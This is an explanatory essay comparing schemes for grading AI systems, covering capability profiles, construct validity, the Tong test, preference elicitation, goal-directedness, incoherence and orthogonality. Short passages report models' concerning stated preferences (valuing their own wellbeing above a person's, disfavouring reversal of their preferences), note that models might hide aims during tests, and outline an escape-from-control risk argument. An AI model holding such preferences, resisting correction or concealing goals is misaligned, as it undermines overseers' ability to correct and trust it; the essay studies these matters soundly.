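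### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that earlier efforts, including the Hendrycks definition, miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their own list of faculties draws on a wider range of evidence than correlations between test scores, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. Studies of patients can reveal divisions between faculties that are hard to see in healthy people. For instance, some people with amnesia can learn new skills but cannot retain new facts, which suggests that the two kinds of learning are separate.

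Eight of the faculties are basic:

- **Perception:** taking in and processing information from the environment.
- **Generation:** producing outputs such as text, speech, movements and computer commands.
- **Attention:** focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions.
- **Learning:** acquiring new knowledge and skills.
- **Memory:** storing and retrieving information over time.
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions.
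- **Metacognition:** knowing one's own abilities and limits, and noticing one's own mistakes.
- **Executive functions:** planning, resisting habitual responses and switching between tasks.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that use several basic faculties at once. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

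The Hendrycks scheme has no separate domain for attention or metacognition. It gives up to 10 points for speed, which Burnell and colleagues do not count as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They would measure speed separately for all kinds of task.

Their protocol for grading a system has three stages:

1. **Test the system.** Evaluators give it many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in difficulty and format, and include some that isolate a single ability. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.
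2. **Test people.** A large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. **Draw a profile.** For each faculty, evaluators calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. They also estimate the uncertainty, since an AI system can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the last stage with three hypothetical systems. The first scores well below people in some faculties, the second scores above the human median in all ten, and the third beats the best person in the sample in every faculty.

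The paper says that the second system would match the capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be ($1/2^{10}$). The real share would be higher, because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, but still much less than half. A system with that profile would therefore have unusually even strengths by human standards.

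Good tests exist for parts of perception, problem solving and world knowledge. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They say they are working with academics on private tests to fill these gaps. They do not treat creativity as a faculty, partly because what counts as a good creative work is so subjective.

*AGC-Bench* (2026) compared the creativity of 224 people and a range of language models on the same five tasks, such as finding new uses for objects and writing short stories. The researchers removed irrelevant answers, then used software to score the rest for novelty and diversity. This avoids arguments about taste, but a very unusual story can still be bad. In the wider benchmark, no model came first in every creative domain, so performance was uneven even within this one ability.

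### Testing memory

The two schemes are easiest to compare on long-term memory, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe their tests in detail. In one, the AI reads a new 3,000-word story with several characters and interlocking plots. After the equivalent of 48 hours of other experiences, it answers questions about the main events, the characters' motives and the themes, but it does not have to remember exact sentences. In a stricter test, it sees a set of 10 to 20 words and later has to name them. It must name at least 90% of the set, and at least 90% of the words it names must be right.

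The questions come in a new session, with internet search and other external tools turned off. In the same session, a model could pass by looking back at the story in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues count this use of the context window as working memory. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term storage.

Burnell and colleagues define memory as keeping track of information over time, however the system does it, and want to know how much the system retains, for how long and how accurately. They don't provide a story or a pass mark. Evaluators following their protocol could use the same story, but they would have to keep it private, add tests in other formats, and give all the tests, including the story, to the human sample.

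A system that gives wrong answers about a story two days after reading it may have forgotten the plot, which Burnell and colleagues would call a failure of memory, or never taken it in, which they would call a failure of learning. To tell which, an evaluator needs to test the system immediately after it reads the story as well as two days later. Hendrycks and colleagues combine the two stages under long-term storage, so a score of zero could reflect either failure.

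Some of the Hendrycks tests also check whether new information replaces old. In one, a user tells the AI that they now weigh 160 pounds rather than 155, and a week later asks it to calculate their body mass index. The AI has to use the new weight without a reminder. Burnell and colleagues include forgetting as part of memory because a system that never discards outdated facts may act on them. They also include remembering to do something at the right moment, such as buying milk on the next visit to a shop. The Hendrycks tests do not cover this directly.

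### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the capacity it is said to measure. In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue that a human test can lose this validity when a machine takes it. They compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

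Counting letters shows how this can happen with an ability. "A Definition of AGI" includes a reading test that asks how many times "r" occurs in "raspberry". An adult who got this wrong would probably have trouble reading. But a language model receives text in chunks called tokens, which often contain several letters, so it doesn't process spelling the way a human reader does. GPT-4 could write a good essay but scored zero on this part of the reading tests. Its failure was much stronger evidence about how it received text than about how well it understood what it read.

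Sühr and colleagues express the problem with a standard model of test scores:

$$X_i=\alpha_i+\lambda_i\,\xi+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the score on question $i$, $\xi$ is the trait the test is meant to measure, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the score depends on that trait, $\alpha_i$ is the starting level, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise. Psychologists estimate these values from the answers of a particular group of people.

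Suppose that for people $\alpha$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 2. Ignoring noise, a person who scores 5 has a trait level of 2, because $1+2\times2=5$. Suppose also that every language model has memorized the answer. Each model then scores 5 whatever its ability, so for models $\alpha$ is 5 and $\lambda$ is 0. Someone who used the values of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ for people would assign every model a trait level of 2, although the models' scores carry no information about the trait.

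Measurement invariance rules this out by requiring that test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Researchers can check for it by estimating the values separately for people and models, then comparing the two sets.

A model can have a similar average score to humans on a questionnaire even if its answers do not depend on the questions. On a personality questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5, a model that always answers 4 would score 4 for "I am talkative" and 2 for the opposite statement, "I am quiet", which is scored in reverse. Its average would be 3, well within the usual human range. Sühr and colleagues note that some language models do answer in roughly this way. They also cite 2026 work by Jung and colleagues, who found that questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality did not reliably predict how language models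 behaved on related tasks.

A high exam score can mislead for the same reason. People who pass the bar exam, which US lawyers take before they can practise, rarely invent court cases, so the exam does not have to test for that. Language models have passed such exams, yet a judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that an AI had generated. The exam was a reasonable guide to a human lawyer's reliability because legal knowledge and care with sources usually go together in people, but they may not in language models.

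Many of these worries predate language models. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) pointed out that developers can study a human intelligence test, solve the general form of its problems themselves and write the solution into a program. The program then passes because of its developers' intelligence, much as Block's machine converses because of its programmers' intelligence. Chollet recommended new tests, designed for AI, that would measure the ability to acquire skills and leave out stored knowledge, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give general knowledge a tenth of the total score.

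The methods that Burnell and colleagues propose answer part of the objection. If a question is private, a system cannot have memorized it and developers cannot have programmed the answer. Varying the format can show whether a success depends on a quirk of one test. A system that recalls a story when answering multiple-choice questions but not when answering in its own words may be guessing from the options. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly advise rephrasing questions to expose memorization. Burnell and colleagues can also reply that they define each faculty by what a system accomplishes, so a machine that reliably keeps track of information has a memory in their sense, even if it works nothing like a human one.

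This reply is convincing as long as the grade describes only the kinds of task in the test. It is less convincing when people use the grade to predict performance on other tasks, which is the main reason for testing faculties. Good results on a private, varied set of planning puzzles may show that a system can solve such puzzles, but not that it can plan a month's work. Burnell and colleagues list construct validity among the main sources of uncertainty in their profiles, and they concede that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

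The tests that Sühr and colleagues want would be hard to calibrate. Psychologists calibrate a test on a sample from a known population, but nobody has settled what the population of AI models is. A public leaderboard listed about 4,500 language models, many of them variants of the same few. It is also unclear whether a model should count as an individual or, since it can adopt many personas, as a population. New models appear so quickly that a calibrated test could soon be out of date. Human tests with new questions and a fresh human baseline are therefore a reasonable stopgap, provided evaluators check whether the scores predict anything outside the test.

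### The model or the whole system

Products built on a language model usually add instructions, search, files where the model can save notes, and sometimes other models. Before grading memory, or almost any other faculty, evaluators have to decide which of these to count as part of the system.

Burnell and colleagues grade a system together with its built-in tools, partly for practical reasons. Developers often do not reveal how their products work, and outsiders may be unable to separate the model from its tools. A bare model's score would also be a poor guide to a product that never runs without them. The researchers add that the human brain has specialized parts too, and that intelligence tests assess the brain as a whole.

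Hendrycks and colleagues are warier of tools. They use the term "capability contortions" for strengths that hide a weakness elsewhere. A model with a long context window can reread weeks of conversation instead of remembering it, but this takes a lot of computation and eventually fails as the record grows. Search can hide a model's unreliable recall of facts, but it does not give the model a memory of its own experiences. They turn tools off when testing arithmetic and long-term memory, but allow search for questions about current affairs, such as who is president of the United States, because a model's training data stop at a certain date.

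The boundary between a tool and a part of the mind is unclear, however. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a future system might store its experiences in an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's internal settings. This would apparently count as long-term memory, while searching a database of past conversations would not. A user who only wants the assistant to remember an address might notice no difference. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the definition lets evaluators set such memory conditions, adapt human tests and weight domains at their own discretion, and argues that they should disclose these choices.

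Suppose an assistant saves a phone number in a file and reads it out two days later. It fails the memory test if evaluators disable the file, as the Hendrycks rules seem to require, but passes under DeepMind's protocol, which treats the file as part of the system. The people in the human sample must then have notebooks, and nearly all of them will pass too. The assistant will outperform almost nobody even with a perfect score, so its percentile is a poor measure of its memory. To get a useful comparison, evaluators would need a harder task, such as finding one remark in a year's worth of notes.

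Which version to test depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to know whether an assistant will remember a patient's allergies should test the complete product, preferably in the hospital's own workflow. Burnell and colleagues agree that tests of faculties are no substitute for this. A developer who wants to know why the assistant forgot an allergy needs to turn its parts off one at a time. Anyone claiming that a model has reached the human level in memory needs results with and without its tools, because the difference shows how much the tools contribute.

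A clear boundary around the system does not help if people credit it with another system's work. Within days of the claims that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. As AGI Society points out, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalize and check it. Astra's profile should therefore include the formalizing and checking but not the proof itself, which belongs in the internal model's profile.

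## Grading by desires and values

A profile of a system's abilities doesn't show what the system will try to do, so some schemes also grade its desires or values. The Tong test, from a research institute in Beijing, treats these as half of intelligence. Desire is harder to define for a machine than memory or arithmetic, because philosophers disagree about what it is even in people.

### What it takes to want something

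The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup, enjoys the thought of tea, keeps thinking about it and judges that tea would be a good idea. In people these signs usually occur together, so it seldom matters which of them is the desire itself, but machines often show some of them without the others.

The most widely held account defines desire in terms of action. In its simplest version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. This is too broad, since a woman who stutters is disposed to stutter but does not want to. A more careful version adds beliefs, so that Nora wants tea if she is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to get her some. This version still faces difficult cases. For example, a nervous tennis player who believes that a certain serve will produce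 a double fault may find herself serving that way, even though she does not want to double-fault.

Other philosophers hold that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it does not. One argument for this view is that we can imagine creatures that feel but never act, and they would still seem to want things. An argument against it is that pleasure seems to be an effect of getting what one wants, so it cannot be the wanting itself.

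Timothy Schroeder bases his account of desire on neuroscience. The brain's dopamine system drives a kind of unconscious learning by reward, and Schroeder holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive that learning. The account implies that a creature could want sunny days without feeling good about them or doing anything to bring them about, which many people find hard to accept.

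Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, looks for desire in the pattern of behaviour as a whole. One can predict what an alarm clock will do from the physics of its parts or, more easily, from what its maker designed it to do. With people and some machines, a third method works better, which is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, a system really does have beliefs and desires if this method reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour.

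The accounts give different verdicts on three familiar kinds of machine.

| Account of desire | Thermostat | Chess program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to act | Yes on the simple version; otherwise only if a temperature reading counts as a belief | Yes, if its calculations count as beliefs | Yes, if the disposition survives changes of wording |
| Pleasure | No sign of it | No sign of it | Unsettled |
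| Reward-based learning | No, because it does not learn | Not if people wrote its rules; arguably, during training, if it learned by playing | Arguably, during training |
| Best interpretation of behaviour | Barely | Yes, within chess | Often within one task; disputed beyond it |

Dennett applies the third method to clams, to lightning, and to the thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires in this sense without being conscious or intelligent. But saying that a thermostat wants something adds almost nothing to our understanding of it, because anyone who knows its setting and the room temperature can already predict what it will do.

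Nobody can follow a chess program's millions of calculations during a game, but an opponent who assumes the program wants to win can predict that it will leave a knight alone if taking it would mean losing a rook. Describing the program as wanting to win is therefore useful, although that desire is limited to the game.

Language-model agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor and a browser, are the hardest case. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), note that coding agents break a large aim into smaller ones, write out a plan, run tests and try again when something fails. They also list reasons to doubt that these agents have desires. The user supplies the goal, and a new session typically starts with nothing carried over from the last. Training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all influence the agent's behaviour,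 with no clear order of priority. The most serious reason is that a small change in the wording of a request can change what the agent does, which makes it hard to see the agent as pursuing anything in particular.

The first two doubts are weak, because an employee's goals often come from a manager and a person with amnesia can still want lunch. Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies to the problem of instability. Perhaps each session creates a separate agent, so one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or perhaps a single stable aim, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour. They consider the question open and think researchers could make progress by testing how well an agent's plans survive changes to the prompt.

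### The Tong test

In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) ask whether a household robot would ignore a crying baby on the floor if it had no instructions or training for that situation. They ask similar questions about a hundred-dollar bill next to a spilled cup of coffee, which a tidy robot might throw away, and about a small child who asks for sharp scissors to play with. No list of rules could cover every such case, so in their view a general system must be able to work out for itself what needs doing.

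The test takes its name from the Chinese character for "general". It places an AI agent in a simulated home, with realistic objects and other agents, and sometimes with people who join in through virtual reality. A task is a pair of conditions, one for the start and one for the end:

$$T=(\phi_{\text{initial}},\ \phi_{\text{target}})$$

Each condition covers every scene that shares certain features. Filling a cup, for example, starts from any scene where the cup is empty and ends in any scene where it is full. Software can vary the objects, layout and people without limit, so developers cannot prepare an agent for the exact scenes it will meet.

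Peng and colleagues want an unlimited supply of tasks because they think no finite number is enough to make a system general. If 100 tasks are not enough, they argue, neither are 101. This argument is flawed, because the same reasoning would imply that no number of grains of sand makes a heap. In practice, Peng and colleagues accept that evaluators can test only a finite selection.

The scheme divides an agent into two systems. The ability system, U, is the agent's understanding of physical and social rules, and has five dimensions: vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning. The value system, V, is the set of things the agent prefers, such as tidiness over mess or cooperation over competition. An agent acts because of its values and uses its abilities to carry out the action. For example, a hungry monkey sets itself the task of getting bananas. It understands gravity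 well enough to know that it can't jump two metres into the air, so it climbs the tree.

Every dimension has five levels. To set the ability levels, the designers drew on the milestones of infant development, the judgement of AI experts and the order in which AI has advanced. For the value levels, they drew on psychological theories such as Maslow's hierarchy of needs. The value levels rise from physiological and survival needs, through emotional and social values, to the values of a group. The levels across all six dimensions define five milestones towards AGI.

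A single chore can require different levels on different dimensions. Cleaning a table might require level 2 in vision, level 3 in motor skills, level 3 in reasoning and level 2 in values. An agent's level on each dimension is the level of the hardest tasks it can complete, which gives it a profile of six numbers.

To test values, evaluators give the agent no instructions and watch what it does. In one scene, a cup stands close to the edge of a table. An agent that moves the cup to a safer place, unprompted, shows that it values safety. An agent that leaves it there may not care, but it may also have failed to see the cup, to realize that it could fall, or to work out how to grip it. Evaluators can separate these explanations only if they have also told the agent to move such a cup and checked that it can.

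The value scale also mixes how rich an agent's values are with whether people would approve of them. Peng and colleagues want the agent's values to match those of human society, so an agent with elaborate aims that nobody else shares would presumably get a low grade. The lowest level, survival, is odd for another reason. An animal has to stay alive to value anything else, but a household robot could look after a baby well without minding whether anyone switches it off, and many owners would prefer one that didn't mind. The designers do recommend safeguards outside the agent to restrict the tasks it sets itself.

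Published results from the Tong test provide much more information about ability than about values. *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract for a 2025 ICLR talk, describes TongTong, a simulated little girl whose own values generate her goals and plans. It reports that the test put her intelligence at the level of a child aged three or four. TongTong's developers also developed the test, so this is weaker evidence than an outside group's assessment would be.

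BIGAI's *General Testing* website has two leaderboards for language models that also process images. On everyday household tasks modelled on early childhood, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 24.53 points, ahead of OpenAI's o3 with 22.88 and GPT-5 with 21.54. On tasks that software generated to suit each new room, people scored 74.74, o3 67.70 and GPT-5 60.76. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Both leaderboards give each model one total, with no separate score for values. The evaluators also set the tasks, so neither leaderboard tests whether a model would respond to a crying baby without being told to.

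### Asking models what they prefer

Researchers can also ask a system what it wants and check whether its answers are consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 possible outcomes, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of these outcomes by answering only "A" or "B". They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, so a model that always answered "A" would be counted as indifferent.

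The researchers then looked for a set of values that would explain the choices. They gave each outcome $x$ an average value $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted chance that a model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$, taken from the bell curve, turns any number into a probability. If $x$ is worth one unit more than $y$ on average and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. The better the formula predicts choices the researchers held back, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

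Larger models had more coherent preferences. The researchers checked for cycles, in which a model prefers a parrot to a painting, the painting to a holiday, and the holiday to the parrot. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of such triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1%. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option they were estimated to value most more than 60% of the time.

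Some of the preferences were unpleasant. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American. It might well deny these preferences if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

The models' choices are coherent, but that doesn't show that the models want the outcomes they choose. A model trained on human writing could use what it learned about people's preferences to predict which answer a person would give, and its answers would also form a consistent ranking. Larger models increasingly agree with one another, which fits this explanation, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data are responsible. They also found that simple programs could read an outcome's estimated value from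 a model's internal activity. This shows that the model represents how desirable an outcome is, but it could do so without wanting the outcome, just as a historian can understand how much Napoleon wanted Moscow without wanting the city too.

Forced choices may also create the preferences they record. Dennett describes a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many. The customer can name a number, but had no desire for that exact number before being asked. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" about lives in two countries is in a similar position. The researchers calculated the ten-to-one ratio from curves fitted to many such choices, so it is a further step removed from the model's answers.

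The best check would be to test whether a model's stated preferences predict what it does when its actions have consequences. The museum question does this only partly, since the model just names a painting. In earlier work, models' answers to questionnaires about racism and morality did not reliably predict their behaviour on related tasks, which is a reason for caution.

### Measuring effort towards a goal

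Behaviour is a better guide to wanting than answers are, but a failure can have two causes. A system may be unable to reach a goal, or it may not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's result with the best result its own abilities would allow:

$$\text{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{result of random choices}}{\text{best result its abilities allow}-\text{result of random choices}}$$

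Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model reaches 16 cm, and its skill at measuring would have allowed 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5, because it achieved half the improvement over random choice that its skill allowed. A model that does its best scores 1, however skilled or clumsy it is.

The experiments used three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height, so a good estimate needed several. Each model first had only to estimate one block's height, as a test of how well it could measure. It then had to measure blocks as the first step in building a tower. The experiments tested other skills in the same way, such as thinking of possible arrangements and carrying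 out a plan.

All eight models took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer did not matter.

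The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests the score reflects something stable about each model. Except for Google's models, they also ranked in a similar order for willingness to rebuild a tower that kept falling down. But the method assumes that a model understands how the small skills fit into the larger job. If it doesn't, poor planning will look like lack of effort. The models' records suggest that they nearly always did understand this, although on some tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

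Everitt and colleagues measured only the effort a model put towards the goal in its instructions. A model trained to give short answers might stop taking measurements early because it was pursuing brevity instead. The score therefore shows how fully a system adopts a goal that someone else gives it, and a low score does not prove that the system has no goals.

Another approach is to infer the goal from the behaviour. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) count behaviour as goal-directed if it is close to the best possible for many simple goals, and they test this definition in small artificial environments. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changes an agent's surroundings to see whether it still heads for its goal. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally hard, but objects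 that merely looked like goals could affect its behaviour. The study also tests whether information about the goal can be read from the agent's internal activity, which matters to philosophers who think a desire must be an internal state as well as a pattern of behaviour.

### Are more intelligent systems more coherent?

In a blog post, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the hot mess theory, which is that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. People are far more intelligent than ants, for example, but they break their own resolutions and work against their own interests. The theory conflicts with many warnings about advanced AI, which are based on the assumption that a very intelligent system would pursue a single aim consistently.

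The evidence in the post came from a survey of 15 people. Four listed 60 entities in total: AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and organizations. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. In every category, entities that ranked higher in intelligence tended to rank lower in coherence.

Using separate raters was a good precaution because nobody could make the two rankings fit a favourite theory, but it does not protect against beliefs the raters shared. If a group of colleagues all think of large companies as clever but chaotic, both rankings will reflect that, and adding more companies will not help. Jakub writes in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that the raters were friends of Sohl-Dickstein and that the evidence is too weak to give the conclusion much support. With only five or six people per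 ranking, one unusual rater can move an entity far up or down the list.

The survey shows, at most, how a small group with similar backgrounds thinks about intelligence and coherence, not how the entities behave. An ant may seem coherent because people see it do only a few things, whereas newspapers report a politician's contradictions.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors. They gave language models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

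$$\text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

A model with a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.01 has an incoherence of 10%. Another with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03 has an incoherence of 75%, even though its total error is less than half the first model's.

The tests included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and Alibaba's Qwen3 family all became more incoherent on questions that took them longer to reason about. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were more incoherent but about as accurate as the others.

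Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to move step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so inconsistency made up a growing share of the remaining error. Averaging several answers made the models more coherent, but an agent usually cannot do this with actions it has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

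Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a harmful goal consistently. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that their measure of incoherence is a ratio. A model with almost no bias and slightly more variance would count as extremely incoherent, even though it would make hardly any mistakes and could still pursue a harmful aim. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. The critique adds that the experiments more or less assume that models don't hide their real aims during tests.

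Bias in a science quiz usually means that a model keeps making the same mistake, which has little to do with wanting anything. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks where they thought the training objective matched what people intended. They accept that if developers train models towards the wrong objective, consistent errors could come to dominate as the models improve. The experiments are therefore good evidence that failures become less predictable when models reason and act at length, but weak evidence about the goals of future systems.

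These results do not contradict Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models are more coherent. That finding was about whether a model's stated preferences form a consistent ranking, while these results are about whether its errors repeat. A person can rank holiday destinations consistently and still make a different mistake each time they try to book one.

### Do richer desires deserve a higher grade?

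The Tong test's levels of value suggest that a system ranks higher as its desires become more complex and more social. This is partly right, because a system that wants fairness within a group needs some idea of groups and fairness. Dennett similarly points out that nobody could want a two-egg mushroom omelette with lightly chilled white Burgundy without language. Complex desires are therefore evidence of the cognition they require. It is also useful for a system to set its own tasks, as the example of the crying baby shows.

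The inference does not work in reverse. A toddler has a rich emotional life but would lose at chess to a program with one fixed aim, which beats every human player. TongTong sets its own goals and was graded at the level of a small child, while GPT-6 Astra, which mostly works on goals that people give it, has solved research-level problems in mathematics. Even among similar models, Everitt and colleagues found no strong relationship between ability and goal-directedness. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers when told what to build, but no better than the other models when it also had to plan them, which lowered its goal-directedness score.

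The steadiness of a system's desires is no better as a measure of intelligence. A thermostat's target stays fixed, and a person who changes career at forty because of new experiences may be showing more intelligence than one who doesn't. Adding points for desires to points for ability would also hide the difference that matters most to anyone deciding whether to use a system, because a capable system with no aims of its own could get the same total as a mediocre one with many.

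### Orthogonality and the two senses of intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a general form of this independence in 2012. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system could be enormously skilled at these and use that skill only to make as many paper clips as possible. There are exceptions, since a very simple mind could not hold a complicated goal, and an agent that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

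The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which are likely. Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful, and Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar preferences. These facts are compatible with the thesis, just as there could be a brilliant surgeon who doesn't want to heal people even though most surgeons do.

Whether the thesis is true depends partly on what desire is. If a desire is a disposition to act, separate from any belief, learning more facts need not change what an agent wants for its own sake. Some philosophers hold instead that to want something is to believe it good. If they are right, and if reasoning can discover facts about what is good, a more intelligent agent should come to want better things. David Lewis argued that treating desires as such beliefs contradicts standard decision theory, though others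 have defended versions that they think avoid the problem.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a different objection in 2021. They pointed out that a common argument for catastrophic risk from AI combines the orthogonality thesis with a second premise:

1. AI may become superintelligent, far beyond human ability, and escape human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So a superintelligent AI could have a goal that is disastrous for humanity, and people could not stop it.

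Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. The first needs general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to question whether one's goals are worth pursuing. The second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching given goals. If the meanings differ, the conclusion does not follow. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second is doubtful, because an agent that can question its goals might give up a terrible one. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first is doubtful, because a system that cannot question its goals would lack an ability that people have. Müller and Cannon accept that an instrumentally intelligent AI could still do great damage.

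Defenders of the argument, including the mathematician Olle Häggström, reply that being able to question a goal is different from having a reason to drop it. A paper-clip maximizer could understand moral philosophy better than any professor and still judge a change of goal by the goal it already has, asking whether becoming moral would lead to more paper clips. Mazeika and colleagues found a faint parallel in current models, in that the larger ones gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strongest preferences had been reversed. The models were only answering questions, and the researchers say the results do not show models resisting change.

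A second reply is that instrumental intelligence is enough for the first premise. Planning, persuading people, earning money and breaking into computers are all ways of reaching a goal, and a system far better than people at all of them would be hard to control whether or not it ever wondered about its purpose. This seems right, and it answers most of the objection. It doesn't settle the older dispute about whether anyone who truly understood that a goal was terrible could go on pursuing it. Someone who thinks that understanding must bring motivation will say that the paper-clip maximizer has failed to understand something, despite all its knowledge. But people would need to be very sure of that view before relying on it for their safety, and they couldn't infer what the system wanted from a high score for reasoning.

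## Scales that climb towards consciousness

A few schemes put abilities, emotions and self-awareness on a single ladder that leads to consciousness. "Consciousness" has two senses that are easy to confuse. A system is functionally conscious if it does what conscious creatures do, such as directing its attention, monitoring its own state and reporting what it notices. It is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, such as the taste of coffee or the pain of a burn. ConsScale, the most detailed of these ladders, grades only functional consciousness.

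### The thirteen levels of ConsScale

Arrabales Moreno, Ledezma Espino and Sanchis de Miguel, three computer scientists at the Carlos III University of Madrid, designed ConsScale for artificial agents. *ConsScale* (2008) defines each level by the parts an agent must contain and the behaviour it must show, and adds rough comparisons with animals and children. The project's website, Conscious Robots' *ConsScale Levels of Consciousness*, describes the levels in more detail. The last column below gives the score of an agent that has everything up to the level in that row and nothing above it.

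| Level | What the agent has | Biological analogy | Child's age | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1: Disembodied | No clear boundary with its surroundings | Amino acid in a protein | – | 0 |
| 0: Isolated | A body that cannot sense or act | Isolated chromosome | – | 0 |
| 1: Decontrolled | Sensors and moving parts with no working link | Dead bacterium | – | 0 |
| 2: Reactive | Fixed reflexes | Virus | – | 0.18 |
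| 3: Adaptive | Memory, new reflexes and a sense of its own body | Earthworm | 1 month | 2.22 |
| 4: Attentional | Attention, and a tendency to rate things as good or bad | Fish | 5 months | 12.21 |
| 5: Executive | Several goals, and the ability to switch between them | Four-legged mammal | 9 months | 41.23 |
| 6: Emotional | Feelings that represent its own condition | Monkey | 1 year | 101.08 |
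| 7: Self-conscious | A model of itself, and the use of tools | Monkey | 18 months | 200.03 |
| 8: Empathic | Models of others as selves, and the making of tools | Chimpanzee | 2 years | 341.45 |
| 9: Social | Lying, accurate reports of its thoughts, and culture | Human | 4 years | 524.54 |
| 10: Human-like | Advanced language, technology and civilization | Human | Adult | 745.74 |
| 11: Super-conscious | Several coordinated streams of consciousness | None | – | 1,000 |

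Levels 6 to 9 also follow four stages in a child's understanding of minds: "I know", "I know I know", "I know you know" and "I know you know I know". The body can be simulated, so software can move up the scale too. An agent reaches a level only if it has every skill at that level and at all lower levels.

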